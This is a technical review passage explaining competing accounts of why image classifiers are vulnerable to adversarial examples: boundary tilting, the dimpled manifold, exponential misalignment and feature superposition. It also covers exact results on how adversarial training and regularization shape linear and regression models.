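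When the boundary passes through the midpoint of the two means, this quantity equals δ. Let a be half the distance between the means. The distance from i to the boundary is a·cos δ, so m(i) lies 2a·cos δ away from i. Reflection doesn't change the distance to the midpoint, so i, j and m(i) all lie on a circle whose diameter runs from i to j. The triangle they form has a right angle at m(i), so its third side is 2a·sin δ. The ratio in the formula is therefore tan δ, and its arctangent is δ. If the boundary passes closer to one mean than to the other, the closer class has the stronger adversarial examples, and the angle alone no longer describes both classes.

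Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give a simpler version. If each class has the same number of images, the average distance from the images to the boundary is a·cos δ, counting the distances of misclassified images as negative. This average is largest for the nearest-centroid classifier, where δ = 0. When δ is 81°, it is 16% of that maximum.

Not all descriptions of the account measure tilt from the nearest-centroid boundary. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) says that the perturbation shrinks as the tilt decreases, which makes sense only if tilt is the angle from the data sheet.

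### What tilting costs in accuracy

A boundary can lean a long way without changing many answers, provided it leans along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have variance 1 along one direction and 10⁻⁶ along another, so that their spread in the second direction is a thousandth of their spread in the first. Both distributions are bell-shaped and centered on the boundary. If the weight vector turns from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ toward the low-variance direction, the fraction of images that change class is

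(1/π) × [arctan(0.001 × tan θ₂) − arctan(0.001 × tan θ₁)]

Tanay and Griffin take θ₁ as 10% of a right angle (9°) and θ₂ as 90% (81°). The tangents are 0.158 and 6.31, so the bracket is about 0.0062. Dividing by π gives the share of images relabeled, 0.2% or one in 500. If the high-variance direction is also the line between the class means, the same turn reduces the average distance to the boundary from 0.99a to 0.16a, a factor of more than six. Turning further, to 99% of a right angle, relabels about 2% of the images and reduces the average distance to 0.016a. If the data don't vary along the second direction, no tilt short of a right angle changes any label.

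So if the data have directions of low enough variance, then for any linear classifier there is another that is almost equally accurate on the data but much easier to fool. Test accuracy can't distinguish the two. The tilted classifier is still linear, and with a weight vector of length 1 its response is no steeper than before. But its score gaps are smaller, so the response is steep relative to them. For linear models, then, tilting is compatible with the 2014 arithmetic and explains why the score gap is small, which that arithmetic did not.

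The calculation shows only that badly tilted classifiers exist. Training would still have to choose one of them.

### Overfitting as the cause of tilt

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary tilts because training overfits, fitting accidents of the training set that don't recur in new data. To test this, they replaced 5% of the toy images with pure noise but kept the labels. No classifier can get more than half of these noise images right except by luck, so the lowest achievable error is 2.5%.

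An SVM with suitable regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle. Without regularization, the SVM classified every training image correctly, including the noise images. To do so, its boundary tilted to 0.97 of a right angle, along a direction that by chance separated the noise images in the training set but was useless for new ones. By the a·cos δ formula, the average distance to the boundary fell from about 34 to about 1.6, or roughly four gray levels per pixel if spread evenly. The perturbations now looked like faint static, much like the one in the panda example.

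This is the most persuasive experiment in the paper. Both classifiers are linear and have the same 10,000 inputs and the same training images, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference between them.

Tanay and Griffin explained in 2018 why the penalty has this effect. When the weight vector is long, scores are large, so images on the correct side of the boundary have almost no loss, and training tilts the boundary to classify the few on the wrong side correctly. When the penalty keeps the weight vector short, every image contributes about equally to the loss, so minimizing the loss maximizes the images' average distance from the boundary.

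Real digits gave the same pattern. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs to distinguish 3s from 7s at seven strengths of regularization, set by a parameter C that is small when regularization is strong. The deviation angle rose from 0.048 of a right angle at C = 10⁻⁵ to 0.92 at the weakest setting, where the average distance to the boundary is about an eighth of its maximum. Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². With weaker regularization, it rose again while training error approached zero. As regularization weakened, the weight vector changed from a recognizable 3-minus-7 pattern into something like random noise, and low-variance directions increasingly dominated it. It never tilted toward directions in which the training images don't vary at all, because those directions can't help the SVM fit the data.

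They based a taxonomy on these results. Its reference point is the most accurate linear classifier possible on the data, or the least tilted one if several are equally accurate.

| Type | Classifiers affected | Source of the adversarial examples | C on 3s against 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The nearest-centroid classifier | The classes are not mirror images of each other | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | Those tilted no further than the most accurate one | Tilt that improves accuracy | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |
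| 2 | Those tilted further than the most accurate one | Tilt that brings no gain in accuracy | 10⁻¹ to 10 |

Types 0 and 1 reflect the limits of what a flat boundary can express, and their perturbations are still interpretable. Type 2 comes from overfitting, and better regularization should remove it. However, type 1 adversarial examples can also be strong. If the most accurate classifier for a problem is strongly tilted, then making a classifier more robust on that problem means making it less accurate.

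A last test complicated the link with overfitting. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training, using two common preprocessing steps. One gave every pixel the same variance, and the other, whitening, gave every principal direction of the data the same variance. After rescaling, a weight penalty no longer discourages the use of directions that hardly vary in the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin chose C for the best performance each time. Equalizing the pixels gave a test error of 1.2% and a deviation angle of 0.95 of a right angle, and an attacker could change the answer by altering pixels outside the digit. Whitening gave an error of 1.5% and a deviation angle that rounded to a full right angle, with adversarial examples about 10⁻¹⁸ away from the originals.

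The whitening result comes partly from rounding errors, which left traces of variance in directions that should have had none. Whitening magnified these traces. The resulting classifier would fail under any disturbance, including random noise, which deep networks tolerate well. The other result is a bigger problem for the theory. Both classifiers did slightly better on new digits than the SVMs trained on raw pixels, even though they were more tilted than any of those SVMs. A strongly tilted classifier can therefore have good test accuracy, and a model may need more or different regularization than its test error suggests.

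### Do deep networks tilt?

Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that deep networks also suffer from type 2 perturbations, through a nonlinear equivalent of tilting, and that suitable regularization might fix this. They based this on how much type 2 perturbations of linear models look like the panda's perturbation, which is weak evidence, since different causes could produce fine-grained noise. They tested no deep network in 2016, and they conceded that they didn't know how to regularize one effectively, or whether it was possible.

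Most of the follow-up work used weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a related penalty on a maxout network and found that it either stalled training or failed to improve robustness. Tanay and Griffin had more success in 2018 with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Raising the weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. The attacker then needed larger perturbations, which looked more like parts of digits, as the overfitting hypothesis predicts. But Tanay and Griffin judged robustness from ten example digits and reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

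Galloway and colleagues argued that most adversarial examples seen in practice are of type 2. They returned to logistic regression on 3s and 7s, starting training from the average 3 minus the average 7 and adding weight decay. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, this model had a 59% error rate, compared with 99% for the 2014 model, but its error on unaltered digits was 4%, up from 1.6%. Because accuracy on unaltered digits fell, part of the gain must come from giving up useful tilt and not just from removing overfitting. On CIFAR-10 they tested a four-layer network that they also trained on PGD examples. The effect of weight decay there was modest for something meant to address the main cause. It typically added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack for budgets below 16 gray levels and slightly reduced accuracy above that.

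Batch normalization, a standard network component, is a counterpart to the rescaling test. It shifts and rescales each unit's activations to a fixed mean and variance within every batch of images. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks with and without it. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on clean images from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%, the same pattern as with the rescaled digits. The group, which again included Tanay, attributed the lost robustness to batch normalization discarding information about distances between inputs, but didn't measure tilt.

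Weight decay had a much larger effect in another of their experiments, which used a small ReLU network trained without batch normalization on digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels. It raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 53.2% to 87.9% and lowered accuracy on clean digits by about half a percentage point. Regularization can clearly help a great deal on easy data, but its results on CIFAR-10 have been disappointing.

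Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries of deep networks directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. They also tested random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary stays close to an image throughout a large subspace. A tilted boundary fits this result better than isolated pockets do, although the measurements don't establish whether the directions lead off the sheet on which the data lie.

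Training method affected these distances much more than test accuracy did. If ordinary overfitting were the main cause, one would expect the boundary to be further away in networks that generalize better. This evidence is only suggestive, because Paiton and colleagues left the connection with overfitting to future work and their main comparison involved only two architectures.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had earlier suggested that the training works by removing the tilt. They trained a generative model to map any image to a similar one on an approximation of the data sheet, then measured the distance from each adversarial example to its mapped version. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples lay closer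 to the sheet when the network was adversarially trained, and closer still when it was trained against larger perturbations. An upright boundary would explain this, because the shortest way across it runs along the sheet toward the other class.

For images, though, Kim and colleagues measured the adversarial examples and not the angle of the boundary, and their approximate sheet is only as accurate as the generative model. They saw the boundary become less tilted only in a two-dimensional toy problem. Galloway and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite in 2018, that adversarial training pushes the classes together, which encourages a network to fit low-variance directions to separate them. As evidence, they cited the noisy-looking filters in the first layer of their PGD-trained network. Neither group measured the tilt of a deep network's boundary, so the disagreement remains open.

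A boundary may also lie close to the data sheet without overfitting. The dimpled manifold model of 2021 proposed that a deep network's boundary stays close to the sheet, and *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved a related result for a simple case. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, and training adjusts only that layer's weights. The training data lie exactly on a flat sheet of d − ℓ dimensions in the d-dimensional input space.

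Each training step changes a neuron's weights by some combination of the training images. It can't alter the part of the weights that is perpendicular to the sheet, so that part keeps its random starting values. It has no effect on any image on the sheet, and the training loss therefore contains no sign of it. As soon as an attacker steps off the sheet, it changes the output. If k neurons are active at a given point on the sheet, the gradient perpendicular to the sheet has, with high probability, a Euclidean norm of at least

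√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and 90% of the input dimensions unused, this is about 0.47, regardless of d. The norm of a typical image grows like √d, while the scores of the images nearest the boundary grow far more slowly, so a step that is small relative to the image's norm should be enough to cross the boundary. A large gradient doesn't prove this by itself, since the network's output may not change linearly along the step. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a small adversarial perturbation exists when ℓ is large enough compared with the number of neurons.

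The 2016 SVMs never tilted along directions without variance, whereas these networks are vulnerable in those directions. It is uncertain how far the proof applies to photographs, because real data have some variance in nearly every direction. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 principal directions hold 90% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do, but the remaining directions also have some variance, and training can act on them.

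Melamed and colleagues showed that smaller starting weights and weight decay both make the network more robust to perturbations off the sheet. Weight decay does this by shrinking the random part of the weights left over from initialization. It would therefore help whether the vulnerability came from overfitted noise or from weights that training never changed, and the experiments with LeNet and CIFAR-10 can't distinguish these two causes.

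## Later accounts based on data geometry and feature interference

Tanay and Griffin worked out boundary tilting only for flat boundaries, and the linear explanation doesn't account for the gradient's direction. Three later accounts, meant to fill these gaps, attribute adversarial examples respectively to how training bends the boundary around the data, to the size of the region a network assigns to each class, and to how a network stores features internally.

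### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, described how a deep network's curved boundary could end up close to the data sheet. In a revised version of the paper, they trained a small network on data lying on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The network learned a nearly horizontal boundary rather than vertical walls between the squares. The boundary stayed close to the sheet, with shallow bulges, called dimples, that took it just below the data of one class and just above the data of the other.

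Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random orientation. In the fast clinging phase, training pushes it toward the sheet wherever it leaves images on the wrong side. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary bends around individual groups of images. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so training favors a large gradient in that direction. An attacker then needs only a short perpendicular step to cross the boundary.

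Shamir and colleagues list "too linear" among earlier explanations that they consider vague, but they keep much of the linear account. They treat the network as almost linear close to an image, and they suggest that its gradient can be steep perpendicular to the image manifold because networks combine a huge number of inputs linearly. They disagree with Goodfellow about the direction of adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow suggested that perturbations point toward the center of another class, which would make them run along the manifold, whereas in the dimpled manifold model they leave it.

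To test this, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the part along the sheet. This ratio, R, is 1 for a perturbation that stays on the sheet and grows as the perturbation turns away from it. Even a random direction gives an R of about √(n/k) for a k-dimensional sheet in n-dimensional space, because only k of its n components lie along the sheet.

The 2021 experiments first used artificial sheets of 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072, where a random direction gives an R of 4.9. On two curved sheets, R averaged 32.8 and 18.1, so the attacks pointed away from the sheet far more than chance would explain. On a flat sheet that a flat boundary could divide correctly, directions off the sheet didn't help the network classify the data, and R was 1.0001, so the attacks stayed almost entirely within the sheet. Melamed and colleagues later proved that networks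 trained on a flat sheet keep a large gradient off it, which fits poorly with this result. The 2021 experiments used weight decay, which may explain the difference.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and rebuilds it. They measured R for PGD perturbations, then ran attacks confined to the sheet and attacks confined to the directions perpendicular to it. The last two columns give the distance each attack needed, relative to the distance an unrestricted attack needed.

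| Images | R, random direction | R, PGD | Distance on the sheet | Distance off the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 364% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 570% | 102% |

The comparison with random directions weakens the case for the model, although Shamir and colleagues consider these results strong support for it. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where perturbations pointed away from the sheet more than a random direction would, and the difference was slight. On MNIST and ImageNet, perturbations lay closer to the sheet than a random direction would.

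A locally linear network would produce almost the same large distances on the sheet, so they add little evidence. If the scores change linearly and the perturbation follows the gradient, an attack confined to the sheet must go R times as far. That predicts 368%, 559% and 550%, close to the measured values. By the same reasoning, an attack confined to k random directions would need about 7, 4.9 and 6.5 times the distance. So on MNIST and ImageNet, an attack is easier on the sheet than in randomly chosen directions.

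The estimates of the sheets were also imprecise. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an adversarial example was only about 0.3 from the original image. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders were each trained on only two classes. A better estimate of the sheet might raise or lower R.

The evidence for the two phases is more direct. Shamir and colleagues followed a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated without falling further. This fits a clinging phase followed by a dimpling phase. But the boundary was already close to the images before training, so clinging explains only part of why the boundary ends up so near them.

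The model also offers a geometric explanation of a 2019 experiment. Researchers trained a network only on adversarial images, each labeled with the wrong class the attacker had aimed for, and it still classified many ordinary test images correctly. They concluded that perturbations contain features that are predictive but not robust. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the perturbations move the two classes off the sheet in opposite directions. The new network's boundary stays close to the displaced images and bends around them to fit their new labels, which brings it almost back to where the attacked network's boundary was. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible.

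Their explanation of why perturbations look like noise is less convincing. They argue that a perturbation perpendicular to the sheet should not resemble the target class, but at least part of the noisy appearance comes from the choice of norm. An appendix to the 2021 version notes that Euclidean perturbations tend to follow the object's outline, while max-norm ones look like uniform noise because of the sign step.

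*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, so no account that relies on leaving it can be the full explanation. Shamir and colleagues found such examples too, though these required larger perturbations. They also acknowledge that they can't yet explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

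The idea that unused dimensions create vulnerability has independent support. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that a gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes a normally trained two-layer ReLU network more vulnerable without affecting how well it generalizes.

### Exponential misalignment

The dimpled manifold model concerns the decision boundary near the data, but in March 2026 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed studying all the images a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which it gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this set fills so much of the input space that any image lies close to it.

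To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" until the network is confident enough. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how many dimensions the resulting images occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, which become almost equal in high dimensions. This measure underestimates the true dimension when the number of samples is limited, so its estimate is treated as a lower bound.

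For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a single class. On ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had similarly high ratios, even when the researchers replaced the description with a meaningless string of letters. The researchers call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

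They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and those sets lay further from random images. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above that of the photographs. Most samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognizable. In one network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, the recognizable samples were a horse, a dog and a deer, and their sets had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

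A simple geometric model treats a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The latter is still a Euclidean distance of about 7, or 32 gray levels per pixel value if spread evenly. The model therefore explains why the distance shrinks as the ellipsoid's dimension grows, but not why the distance is so small for real adversarial examples.

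The correlation across networks is clear, but its cause is less clear. The sampling method itself links dimension and distance. Uniform noise has equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072, the maximum. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, and their ratio will be close to that maximum whatever the shape of the set. A short distance could therefore be the cause of a high measured dimension rather than its result.

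The comparison with human concepts is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues measured the human set from ordinary photographs and the network's set from altered noise. A person would still recognize a cat in a photograph with any faint pattern added, so the human set also extends a little way in every direction.

A high-dimensional class region does not necessarily make a classifier vulnerable, because the region's position also matters. In Tanay and Griffin's robust linear classifier, each class region extends in all 10,000 dimensions but lies far from the images of the other class.

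Salvatore and colleagues object to the linear theory, citing the advantage of multi-step attacks and the arguments of Tanay and Griffin. They agree that high dimension causes adversarial examples, but they mean the dimension of the network's own class regions, which training can reduce, rather than the number of pixels. Their hypothesis allows the network's response to be straight or curved. It also doesn't specify how steep the response is, although a network that becomes confident after a tiny change must respond steeply.

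### Interference between features in superposition

In a third account, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue that networks are vulnerable partly because they store information compactly. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "has wheels". Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some of them overlap.

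Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents "wheels" along the direction (1, 0) and "fur" along (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the layer's activation extends along that feature's direction. If the activation moves by 1 along "wheels", the reading for "fur" rises by the cosine of 60 degrees, which is 0.5, although the image contains no more fur. If the two directions were perpendicular, the "fur" reading wouldn't change. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular features, so a third must interfere with at least one of them.

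With many features of unit length, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + (the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × cos θᵢⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two directions. In ordinary images only a few features are active at once, which keeps the sum small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in combinations that natural images don't produce. If 100 features each have a cosine of 0.1 with "fur" and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the reading for "fur" rises by 0.5.

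This account keeps the 2014 idea that many small effects add up, but applies it to features instead of pixels. The mapping from pixels to features may be highly nonlinear, as long as later layers depend on the features approximately linearly. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the linear one. In their view, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the arrangement of features determines which directions the model is sensitive to.

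They tested this first on an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compressed the inputs into m numbers and then computed k scores from them. Because the task has an exact rule, they could check whether an attack had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer.

When m equaled k, the network learned perpendicular directions for the classes, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. Like Tanay and Griffin's toy problem, this shows that a linear network need not be vulnerable. With m fixed at 2, raising k from 2 to 8 reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%. Some of that drop may occur because more rival classes make close decisions more common.

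Stevinson and colleagues also report that PGD perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best perturbation predicted by their theory. But in a linear network, that prediction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD already follows, so the match confirms that the attack works as expected. The stronger evidence for superposition is that the adversarial examples disappeared when features no longer overlapped.

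For real images, they trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and compressed the final representation to m numbers before computing the class scores. They then tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10. A high correlation is hard to avoid at m = 2, since ten scores that depend on only two numbers can't vary independently.

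Overlap had much less effect on whether attacks succeeded. As m rose from 2 to 10, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly constant accuracy under attack as evidence that reduced capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability. The same result counts equally against the idea that overlap in the final layer is the main cause. Superposition in earlier layers might still contribute, but they didn't vary it. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

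The account also gives a different reason to be careful with weight decay. Tanay and Griffin hold that penalizing large weights reduces tilt. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the representation's effective dimensions from 29 to 6 across the range they tested, and made perturbations follow the overlap between classes more closely. They suggest that ordinary regularization may therefore create vulnerability. But the experiment measured the structure of the perturbations, not how easily they succeeded, so it doesn't show that weight decay made the networks less robust.

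Superposition means that feature directions overlap, which is different from individual neurons responding to several features. If most neurons in a layer responded mainly to one feature each, those features would lie close to separate axes and overlap less, which would limit the interference that layer could cause. This wouldn't rule out superposition as an explanation of adversarial examples, because weak secondary responses in many neurons could still add up under attack. Overlap is also unavoidable when a network computes scores for more classes than it has dimensions to represent them. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so its class directions can't all be perpendicular, however specialized its neurons are.

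## When a linear classifier is vulnerable

The 2014 paper claimed that linear behavior in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin responded with a linear classifier that has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Exact arithmetic can settle this dispute for linear classifiers, because their slope is the same everywhere. It shows that linearity alone is not enough, and what else must be true for tiny changes to fool a linear model.

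### The distance to a flat boundary

A perturbation of norm at most ε can change a linear score w·x + b by up to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. To reach the boundary, the change has to cancel the score, so the distance from x to the boundary is

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

For a max-norm budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights.

In the toy problem where the right half of each image is black or white, suppose the right half has N pixels, each with weight 1, and the pixels in the noisy left half have weight 0. A bias of b = −N/2 puts the boundary at mid-gray. An image with a black right half scores −N/2, and the absolute weights sum to N, so its max-norm distance from the boundary is (N/2)/N = 0.5. The distance is the same for 5,000 pixels as for five million because N cancels.

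The max-norm distance from x to the boundary is the average of the evidence from each input, weighted by the absolute values of the model's weights. The evidence from input i is the amount by which xᵢ differs from cᵢ in the direction that favors the model's answer, where c is any fixed point on the boundary. Adding inputs that carry as much evidence as the existing ones leaves the average unchanged, while adding inputs that carry less lowers it if the model gives them weight.

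### A weak signal spread over many inputs

Suppose that each input is a list of 10,000 numbers. In one class every number has mean +0.02, in the other −0.02, and in both classes each number also has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A single number gives almost no information about the class. A classifier with equal weights adds the numbers, and the total has mean +200 in one class and −200 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The total therefore has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

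An attacker can shift every number against the correct class by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the noise already in each number. This moves the total by 400, so the average total goes from 200 to −200 and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3%.

A linear classifier can reach the same accuracy without being so fragile. If a single input had class means of ±2 and the same noise, a classifier using only that input would also be right 97.7% of the time, and a shift of 0.04 would reduce this to 97.5%. The two linear classifiers differ in how much signal each input carries relative to its noise, and so in how many inputs they have to combine.

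It is not obvious that the shifted inputs are adversarial examples. Shifting the inputs of one class by 0.04 in every coordinate gives them exactly the distribution of the other class, so nobody who saw only these 10,000 numbers could tell a shifted input from a genuine member of that class. The classifier also passes the mirror test of boundary tilting, because reflecting one class in its boundary gives the other. By that criterion it has no adversarial examples, even though a minute change to each coordinate destroys its accuracy. The new answer is a mistake only if something other than the weak signal determines the correct label.

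*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task with d weak inputs and one strong input. Each weak input has unit noise and a mean of +η or −η, matching the sign of the label. The strong input equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p. For p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, and no max-norm change below 1 can flip its answer. Averaging the weak inputs gives more than 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d, but a max-norm change of 2η is then enough to reverse the sign of their means.

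They proved that no classifier can avoid this choice. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack with a budget of 2η is at most r × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. The bound holds even for nonlinear classifiers and unlimited training data. So for these data, the vulnerability comes from pursuing accuracy, not from linearity or overfitting.

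### What adversarial training does to the weights

Linear classifiers trained on the same data can still differ greatly in robustness, because different training rules produce different weights. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine with η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Minimizing the worst-case loss instead gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs.

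The logistic version, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked out in 2014, makes the mechanism visible. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The ordinary loss of logistic regression is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) is the logarithm of 1 + eᶻ, a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. An attacker with a max-norm budget ε can lower y(w·x + b) by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Since softplus always increases, the worst-case loss is exactly

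softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

No search for adversarial examples is necessary, because the formula already contains the best attack.

In the weak-signal data, a weight wᵢ of the correct sign on a weak input raises the average value of y(w·x + b) by η|wᵢ| but lets the attacker lower it by another ε|wᵢ|. If ε is larger than η, using the input therefore lowers the average under attack. Because softplus is convex, the input's noise raises the expected loss further, so the best weight is exactly zero. Adversarial training thus discards thousands of useful but fragile inputs. If the data contained no strong input, it would discard everything and leave a classifier no better than chance. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar cutoff when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training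 gave them none.

The worst-case loss resembles logistic regression with an L1 penalty, except that the norm sits inside the softplus instead of being added to the loss as λ‖w‖₁. An L1 penalty pushes the weights down with constant strength λ. Adversarial training pushes them down with a strength that varies by example, equal to ε times the logistic function of ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b). If the attacker can move the score by 2, the push is 0.73ε for an example with a score of 1 in favor of the correct class, and about 0.0003ε for an example with a score of 10. An example almost stops shrinking the weights once the model classifies it so confidently that the attack barely changes the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered the L1 penalty more pessimistic, though they added that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

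Standard weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which limits sensitivity to Euclidean attacks more directly than to max-norm attacks. For example, a model with 10,000 weights of 0.01 and a model with a single weight of 1 both have a sum of squares of 1, so they incur the same penalty. But the absolute weights sum to 100 in the first model and 1 in the second, so a max-norm attack of the same size moves the first model's score a hundred times as far.

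On the 2014 maxout network, an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights stalled training even with a coefficient of 0.0025, whereas adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that the penalty overestimates what an attacker can do. With several classes, it is calculated as if the attacker could perturb each class score separately, but a single perturbation can rarely line up with every class's weights. Hidden layers make the overestimate larger.

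That explanation is plausible, but the two coefficients are hard to compare. The penalty adds up the weights of every unit in the layer, so even a small coefficient can produce a large total. The experiment also used a deep network, for which neither formula is exact.

### Exact results for linear regression

Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, allows an even more complete analysis. If the prediction is x·β and the attacker may change x by at most ε, the worst-case squared error on one example is

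(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖\*)²

The attacker adds ε‖β‖\* to the size of the model's existing error. Unlike in logistic regression, the pressure to shrink the coefficients never disappears, because even a perfect fit leaves a squared error of ε²‖β‖\*².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out what minimizing this error does as the budget grows. When there are more coefficients than training examples, many choices of β usually fit the data perfectly. For every positive budget up to a threshold that they computed from the data, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. It doesn't give up any accuracy on the training set, and all budgets in that range give the same solution. At the other extreme, setting every coefficient to zero is optimal exactly when

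ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

Here X holds the training inputs, y holds the target values, and the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attack. For a max-norm attack, the numerator is the largest absolute value, across features, of the sum of feature times target over the training examples. Once the attack budget exceeds this ratio, no feature is informative enough to justify the error an attacker could cause through it.

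Between these extremes, training against max-norm attacks behaves like the Lasso (regression with an L1 penalty), and training against Euclidean attacks behaves like ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients from max-norm training were almost identical to the Lasso's as the penalty varied. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported that max-norm training sets many coefficients to exactly zero, as it does with the weak inputs above.

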